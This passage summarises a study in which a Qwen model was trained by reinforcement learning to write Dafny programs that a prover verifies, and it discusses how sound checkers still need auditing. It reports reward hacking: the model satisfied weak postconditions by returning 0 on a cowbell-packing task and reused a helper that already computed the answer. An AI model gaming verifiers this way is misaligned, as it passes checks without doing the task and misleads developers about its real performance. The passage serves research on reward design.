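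In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found this problem while training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 APPS problems translated into Dafny. A program earned a reward of 1 if the prover verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that changed the conditions or told the prover to skip verification earned no reward.

The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Allowing for the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have been verified, but some of them didn't solve the problem. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero (`ensures result >= 0`), and the model returned 0. In another, the conditions included a function that already calculated the answer, and the model called it, which produced a correct program but taught the model little.

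Tan looked closely at only five logged problems, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from such cases. Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose conditions seemed faithful and not too easy to exploit. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. Letting the model see the prover's error messages and try again worked better, raising the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

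The lower scores show that even a mathematically sound checker needs the kind of audit that test suites need, since the prover made no mistake when it accepted a program that returned 0. They don't measure how much the first model had exploited its tasks, because the two runs used different problems and output formats.

Writing complete conditions can also be much harder than writing tests. Tan gives the example of a team of experts who took a month just to state one important theorem in the language of a proof assistant. Published verification projects often have three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. A model can write the proof, but to train on ordinary software issues, a developer would first have to turn each short description into precise conditions. Any requirement the developer left out would go unchecked on every input.
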